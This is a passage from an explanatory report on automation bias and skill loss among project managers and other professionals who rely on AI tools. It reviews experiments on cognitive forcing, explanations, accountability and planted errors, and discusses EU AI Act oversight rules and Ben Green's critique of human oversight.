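The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15% of the total, though Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them more. People also need this skill to check an AI's work.

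More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, so the problem wasn't limited to beginners. The result depended heavily on how people used the assistant.

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
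| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who were keen to learn may have both asked more questions and tried harder to remember the answers. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a month later. A trainee manager who asks why a forecast has risen may likewise learn more than one who copies the figure into a report, but nobody in this experiment managed a project.

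Unaided skill was also hard to measure in the early trials. In one, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in another about 25% did so despite clear warnings not to. Shen and Tamkin then switched to a platform where they could check screen recordings. An employer that tested its managers online without supervision could get equally unreliable scores.

Two other studies suggest that the way people use AI matters. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who asked for AI help did worse once they had to work without it. Participants chose whether to ask, so part of the difference may be because people who needed help were more likely to ask for it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who practised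 in a style associated with AI improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to elite competitions that prohibit AI. Those competitions may select people who use AI alongside practice rather than in place of it.

### Reports of thinking less

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used generative AI at work. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more.

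This survey didn't measure skill, unlike the colonoscopy studies and the programming quiz. A manager may put less thought into a status report because the software has done the tedious part, and still be just as able to write one. People can also misjudge how much they have thought or learned, though their impressions are sometimes right. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers with AI said they had learned less, and they also scored lower on the quiz.

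Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, express the results of tests without AI as a rate:

skill drift = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) ÷ time between tests

If the unaided score of the manager in the earlier example took five years to fall from 70 to 60, the drift would be −2 a year. Di Santi and Florida tried the measure only in a computer simulation. A negative result wouldn't prove that the tool caused the decline, because the later projects might be harder to forecast. The department would need to compare managers who used the tool with similar managers who didn't.

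Nobody has yet measured AI's effects on skill on a large scale. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments can measure learning but involve few people, while records of AI use at work cover many people but don't show what they have learned. The paper doesn't treat the current evidence as proof that AI is eroding learning across the workforce.

### Skills that may not be worth keeping

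Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Few managers now work out by hand which chain of tasks determines a project's finish date, because scheduling software does it. Shen and Tamkin similarly expect remembering the exact form of commands to matter less in programming as AI tools spread, and they left code writing out of their quiz.

One expert, in a reaction published by the Science Media Centre in London, responded to the Polish study with "who cares if more cancer is identified", but also gave the counterargument that a biased AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. The Polish results also cast doubt on the premise that AI helps doctors identify more cancer, since doctors using it found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced.

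For managers to give up forecasting safely, four things would have to be true of the AI:

- It is available whenever someone needs a forecast, including when the supplier has a fault or the project's records are incomplete.
- Managers who can't forecast do as well with it as managers who can, on unusual and expensive projects as well as on average.
- People can detect its failures without being able to forecast themselves.
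- It also handles any other work that depends on the skill, such as judging whether a contractor's recovery plan is realistic.

Scheduling software comes close to meeting all four conditions for its own calculations. AI forecasting may soon meet the second for many projects, because the best systems now roughly match professional forecasters on short-term public questions. The third is harder to meet because a wrong cost forecast can look reasonable for years.

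Managers' loss of skill matters less if AI failures are rare and obvious. Suppose managers get ten fewer decisions right in every 100 they make unaided, but the AI is unavailable for only five decisions in 100. On average, they would then get one fewer decision right in every 200, and regular training to prevent this might not be worth the expense. The case for training is stronger if the unaided decisions concern the largest projects, or if the AI gives a wrong answer that only a skilled manager would question.

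### The tasks managers expect to give up

In *Beyond replacement* (2025), Mariani and Mancini asked 32 project professionals from six European countries how AI would affect 30 of their tasks. The study covers analytical AI, such as predictive models, rather than language models. Participants voted in summer 2023, discussed the results and voted again two days later. The table shows the second vote for the tasks closest to risk warnings and for two leadership tasks.

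| Task | AI will replace people | AI will support people | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring costs and cash flows | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| Developing the schedule | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| Estimating costs | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| Estimating how likely each risk is | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| Identifying risks | 22% | 78% | 0% |
| Responding to risks | 3% | 81% | 16% |
| Making decisions and solving conflicts | 0% | 16% | 84% |
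| Coaching and motivating the team | 0% | 16% | 84% |

Participants expected AI to take over much of the calculation and leave the decisions to people, a division similar to the one Bainbridge warned about. A manager who no longer estimates the likelihood of a risk must still decide how much to spend on preventing it, and may be less able to tell when the AI's estimate is wrong. One participant feared that an AI monitoring a whole project could miss the failure of a single sub-project with its own budget.

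These votes are expectations and don't show that AI has replaced anyone. Mariani and Mancini recruited participants partly through personal contacts and left them free to imagine different technologies. Participants voted only 17 to 15 that AI would replace people in estimating the likelihood of risks. AI has improved greatly since 2023, so the same people might vote differently now.

### Confidence and job insecurity

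Tao (2026), in *AI's Dual Impact on Project Managers' Well-Being*, surveyed 181 project managers, mainly in the UK and China, for the Association for Project Management. They averaged 3.5 years of project management experience, and about 60% worked for organisations that used AI or other advanced software on projects. Those who used AI more were more confident in their abilities but more worried about their jobs. One manager said AI was good at crunching numbers but described lying awake "wondering if I'll be needed in five years".

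The survey recorded feelings at one point in time, so it cannot show whether using AI makes managers insecure, insecure managers take up AI to avoid falling behind, or both. Tao reports whether these links are positive or negative, but not how strong they are.

Greater confidence does not show greater skill. One of the statements used to measure confidence was about the ability to use new technologies such as AI, so managers who already used AI had an obvious reason to agree. A manager could also become more confident with the software but get worse at forecasting without it.

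Tao advises organisations to tell managers that AI will assist rather than replace them. This might reassure people, but the survey can't show whether the claim is true.

### A consultancy with chatbot managers

Dacre and Kockum (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Management*, describe a medium-sized European technology consultancy that was growing quickly but didn't want to add layers of management. It built three chatbots into its internal messaging system to do work that middle managers traditionally do, including monitoring working hours, allocating staff and equipment, passing on information and handling routine administration.

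The firm deliberately gave the tasks to software, so this is open delegation rather than displacement. The case is not evidence that chatbots pushed managers out of their jobs, because the firm wanted to avoid creating management posts in the first place. A single consultancy whose staff work with technology is also weak evidence of how a builder or a government department would fare.

The tasks overlap with those in the Milan study. In its second vote, 72% of participants expected AI to replace people in monitoring whether staff and equipment were available, but none expected this for monitoring team members' performance. The consultancy's chatbots track hours, which is only a small part of judging how well someone works.

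People often learn to run large projects by first coordinating small ones, checking hours and finding out why a task is late. A firm that has chatbots do this work from the start may have trouble finding its next senior managers, and will have to give future managers another way to learn.

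## Ways to keep human judgement independent of the warning

A manager's judgement is independent of a warning if it can differ from the warning because of information the software lacks, such as a delivery that isn't in the database yet. The two can still agree. A manager who checks the site and reaches the same forecast as the software gives the board a second piece of evidence, while one who reads the software's forecast first and is swayed by it mostly repeats what the board already has.

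This repetition can distort a decision. Suppose a manager would put the chance of a late school opening at 20%, sees the software's 60%, and moves halfway, to 40%. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells gave their AI about that much weight. If the board then averages the manager's 40% with the software's 60%, it gets 50%. The board meant to weigh the two views equally, which would have given 40% from the manager's original 20%, but it has given the software three quarters of the weight. Rosbach and colleagues found that the pathologists moved their estimates towards the AI's figure whether this made them more or less accurate.

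### Estimating before seeing the warning

Managers can write down their own estimate before they see the software's, so that they have something to compare it with. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a design feature that makes people think when they make a decision.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such features with 199 online participants. Each participant looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation at once. Others saw the advice only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button, depending on their group. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

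| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With forcing, the share of right answers when the AI was wrong more than tripled, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short delay.

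Forcing made no significant difference overall. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the scored questions, the averages imply that forcing reduced correct answers from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing would reduce correct answers overall if the AI were wrong less than about a fifth of the time. However, the five-point loss is inferred from rounded averages and could be due to chance.

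Participants also found the systems with forcing more complex, and most of the benefit went to people who enjoy demanding thinking. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, had 288 participants judge loan applications with AI advice and found no difference in accuracy between such people and others. But participants saw the advice immediately, so the study doesn't show who benefits from forcing.

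*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), a newer trial, tested a more complicated kind of judgement. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom scenarios. Half of the AI's recommendations matched an expert panel's answer, and half contained a plausible error. When the advice was misleading, trainees who had recorded their own judgement first were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%. This small difference could be due to chance, though the study can't rule out that judging first lowers accuracy by more than this.

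The benefit depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. If it had been right nine times in ten, the same rates would have given 64.0% for trainees who judged first and 63.3% for those who didn't. Recording an estimate first therefore mainly protects against a tool that is worse than people think, such as one newly applied to an unfamiliar type of project.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* is weaker evidence than it seems for having people judge a risk before they see the AI's warning. In its two experiments on legal judgements, people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong assessment were more accurate than people who had. This shows that wrong advice reduces accuracy, but not that judging first protects the final judgement.

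Judging first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so they could have gained from listening to it, although those who saw its findings at the start did only marginally better. Recording a diagnosis first took no more time overall.

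A project manager who writes "on schedule" then has that forecast to defend as well. Writing a probability instead, such as "30% chance of a late opening", might make it easier to raise the estimate to 50% later without admitting a mistake, though none of these experiments tested that.

The form should also let people say they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to judge 35% of the time without AI advice but only 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice to just 7%, though it also made them more willing to override the AI and more often correct. A board member who doesn't know whether a school will open on time is more likely to admit it before seeing the software's number.

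Another way to make people think is to have the AI argue against their view instead of recommending an answer. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) found that this reduced over-reliance but made people reject good advice more often.

### Explanations people can check

An explanation could protect independence by showing the manager what information the software used, and so what it left out. On average, though, explanations have done little for accuracy. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. Adding an explanation to the AI's advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). The gain was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with the lowest, which could be due to chance. Much of the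 apparent benefit may therefore come from weaker studies.

The average is small partly because two effects cancel out. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2020) had people judge whether beer reviews were positive, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. The explanations made people agree with the AI more often both when it was right, which helped, and when it was wrong, which did harm. This happened even though participants learned the correct answer after every review.

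Fluent explanations from language models can have the same effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 320 people predicting someone's income or whether a student would pass. The explanations made people follow both the AI's right and wrong predictions more often, with no gain in accuracy. Professional training may not be enough protection. *From model failure to system harm* cites a trial with 457 clinicians in which a biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations drawn on the images did not significantly help.

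*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason for these failures, which is that people have little reason to check an explanation if checking takes as much effort as doing the task. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI in hard mazes, where checking the explanation took much less work than solving the maze, but made no difference in easy ones. Over-reliance also fell when explanations were easier to understand and when a correct answer paid more.

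This account fits an unusually positive result on questions from the US law school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw only the AI's answers were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also saw a language model's explanations were right 72.5% of the time. The explanations group followed more of the AI's correct answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and were also right more often when the AI was wrong (47.5% against 27.5%). These figures imply that the AI alone was right on 60% of the questions, so people with explanations outperformed it. The questions contain everything needed to check the explanations, but Bansal and colleagues found no gain from short expert explanations on the same kind of test, so being easy to check isn't enough.

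A useful explanation of a project warning would point to something the manager can verify. A manager can check "The windows are six weeks late" with one phone call. Checking "Projects with this spending pattern usually overrun" would mean examining the records of many other projects, so a busy manager is likely to either accept it or ignore it.

### Accountability for how people decide

Accountability means having to explain and justify a decision to someone else. It could counter the tendency, described in *Check the box!*, for people to feel less responsible for a task they share with an automated system. It might help because, according to *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers*, people who expect to justify a choice to an audience whose preferences they don't know are more likely to consider alternatives and criticise their own reasoning in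 advance. If they know what the audience wants, they can supply it instead, so a board chair who wants honest estimates should speak last.

Experiments on accountability have had mixed results. Making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues. In 2000, however, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

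People's judgement also depends on what they are held accountable for. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found in 1992 that people put less money into a failing course of action when they expected others to judge how they had decided, not just the outcome. A project manager who answers only for the result has a reason to continue a failing project in the hope that it recovers. Outcomes also depend on luck, so a manager who ignored a good warning and still finished on time would seem to have decided well.

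When people are held accountable for their process, they can produce the paperwork without doing the thinking. APM's *Cognitive security*, a guidance article for project professionals, recommends recording where AI influenced a decision and what human validation took place before anyone acted. "Validated by the project manager" would satisfy that advice without showing what was checked, whereas a later reader could repeat the check described in "Called the window supplier on 3 March and saw the delivery note".

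### Planted errors and practice without AI

An organisation can test whether people still check a machine's outputs by deliberately including some wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

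That study used planted errors only to measure over-reliance, but they might also reduce it by giving people a reason to expect mistakes and stay alert. Airport security uses a related method, in which software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage to keep screeners searching and test whether they notice.

Planting fake warnings among live project warnings would waste staff time on reviews and might make managers trust the system less. In the 200-project example, adding five fake warnings to the sensitive system's 43 would lower the share that are correct from 37% to 33%. Hiding a correct warning would be worse, because a real project could suffer.

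Trainers could use finished projects to test which managers check a forecast against the evidence. A trainer could give managers the file of an old project as it stood in its twelfth month, along with a forecast that is sometimes deliberately wrong, and reveal the final cost the same afternoon. The trainer would have to choose projects the managers don't recognise. Managers who know they are being tested may also check more carefully than usual.

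Regular practice without the tool addresses the loss of skill more directly. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because it was concerned that heavy use of autopilots was weakening their skills. There is little evidence that practice works for managers. Two weeks after the main experiment, Yan's trainees took a test without AI. Those who had judged first scored 47.2%, compared with 40.8% for those who had seen the advice first, but the difference could be due to chance.

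A department could ask managers to forecast one project in four without the software's help. The software would keep running, and a colleague would pass on any warning as soon as the manager had filed the forecast, so the project would lose little protection. The department would get a record of how well its managers forecast alone. The main drawback is the time this would take managers.

### Warnings that look false because they worked

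Feedback would help managers learn when to trust the tool, as Berger and colleagues' analysis suggests, but a project's outcome may not be known for years. By then the manager may have moved on, and the department may have replaced the software. People may also have changed the outcome by heeding the warning.

If the department reviewed all 43 projects with warnings and prevented 10 of the 16 overruns that would have followed, its log would list only six overruns for those projects.

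| | Without any action | In the department's log |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings followed by an overrun | 16 of 43 (37%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Overruns that had a warning | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

In the log, a system that was right 37% of the time appears to have been right 14% of the time. That is below the earlier 20% threshold for a worthwhile review, so the reviews would seem to have wasted money. The system appears less accurate as managers prevent more of the overruns it warns about, and if they had prevented all 16, it would appear never to have been right.

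The log can also make a false alarm look correct, for example when a manager responds to the warning by replacing a supplier and the change itself delays the work.

Comparing the warnings that managers heeded with those they ignored won't solve the problem. Managers tend to ignore the warnings they have reason to doubt, so the ignored ones may have been less reliable from the start. Other records and comparisons are more useful:

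- **A test on finished projects.** The department runs the software on old projects from before it was in use, giving it only the data available at the time. Nobody could have reacted to its warnings, so the outcomes are undistorted, though old projects may differ from current ones.
- **A silent trial.** The software runs on live projects for a period, but nobody involved in them sees the warnings. This tests the tool on current work at the price of leaving true warnings unheeded.
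- **A record of what each review found.** Before anyone fixes the problem, the reviewer writes down whether there was one, such as a supplier who really was six weeks late. The reviewer still has to judge whether it would have caused an overrun.
- **Random delays.** The department picks some low-risk warnings at random and doesn't act on them, then compares those projects with the rest.

Randomly delaying the response to some warnings gives the clearest evidence of what acting on them achieves, but it requires many projects. Under the earlier assumptions, a review gained about 0.86 units per warning on average, so leaving 10 of the 43 warnings without a review would give up about 8.6 units. The department would expect three or four overruns among those ten projects but could easily see from one to six. Several departments would have to pool their results to learn much, and none should delay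 reviews where a failure could hurt someone.

### One project board meeting

A single board could build these remedies into its routine. Suppose it oversees a HK$300 million school due to open in September. The board agrees what will trigger action when the project begins, because agreement is easier before anyone has a reputation to protect. A red warning leads to a two-day review by someone outside the project team. If the review finds that a delivery needed for the opening is more than three weeks late, the board either pays for a second crew or changes the date.

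A week before the March meeting, the board's secretary sends out the site report, delivery dates and spending figures, but not the software's rating. The manager and each board member privately write down the chance that the school will open late if nothing changes, with their main reason, or say that they don't know. The manager writes 20%, and the others' answers range from 25% to 45%.

At the meeting, the secretary reveals a red warning. In the graded version of the earlier example, 53% of red warnings were correct. Before giving an opinion, the chair asks what could explain the gap between the warning and the human judgement. The manager says that the missing windows arrived yesterday. The software didn't have that information, so an independent judgement should produce this kind of difference. The secretary checks the delivery note.

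The board can still override the trigger, but it has to record why, for example "Windows delivered, note attached, fitting starts Monday, check again on 1 April." It also has to give a reason for accepting the warning, so that accepting isn't the easier choice.

Later, the secretary scores the manager and the software with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better. If the board took no action and the school opened late, the manager would score (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 and the software (0.53 − 1)² = 0.22. If it opened on time, they would score 0.04 and 0.28. A single project is almost no evidence of who forecasts better, so the board would need to compare average scores over several dozen forecasts.

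If the board acted, the opening date would be a poor test of forecasts that assumed nothing would change, so the secretary could score them against the review's findings instead. Forecasts of nearer events, such as whether all the windows will be installed by 15 April, would provide feedback within weeks.

Doing this for all 43 warnings could easily become a formality, so the department might do it only for the 19 red ones. Nobody has tested the full procedure on project boards. The evidence for its parts comes mostly from online studies of people making short, unfamiliar decisions.

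### What EU law says about automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems and mentions automation bias by name. Developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it.

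Some experiments support remedies that change what people do, either by having them make their own estimate before they see the warning or by giving them something they can check. A training slide that only makes people aware of automation bias might have no effect.

Most project warning tools probably fall outside Article 14. The Act's main list of high-risk uses covers areas such as recruitment, education, credit, policing and the safe operation of critical infrastructure, but not forecasting what a school will cost. The list also includes managing employees, so a project tool could qualify if it evaluated individual workers or assigned tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. A tool that served as a safety component in running a road or water network could also qualify, but predicting the cost of building one is a different use.

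The original Act applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, backed those dates in spring 2026. An organisation with a tool that might qualify should check the dates in the amended Act.

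### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably.
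3. The promise of oversight nevertheless makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm.
4. When the algorithm fails, the blame falls on the person who was supposed to be watching it, and not on those who chose or built it.

A project department could easily end up with a manager signing off forty ratings in an afternoon. The signatures would prove that a person was present, but not that anyone could have spotted a bad rating.

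People sometimes catch the mistakes, as hotline staff in Allegheny County seem to have done. But those staff could look up the correct records, so their success supports human oversight only where reviewers can do the same.

Another reply to Green's criticism is that the policies ask for the wrong kind of oversight. *From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that a clinician's presence is not enough without the knowledge to judge the output, time to think, authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. A manager with ten projects and no power to stop work lacks at least the time and the authority. This reply accepts much of the criticism but treats it as a reason to improve oversight.

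Removing the person doesn't make a flawed algorithm any safer, and Green doesn't simply propose that. Green would make an agency show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then open the case to public review. This could delay useful tools, and a small department might struggle to gather the evidence. For software that only prompts a review, a short trial might be enough. If the software could stop a project's funding, the department would need to show that its managers can recognise wrong warnings before citing their approval as a safeguard.
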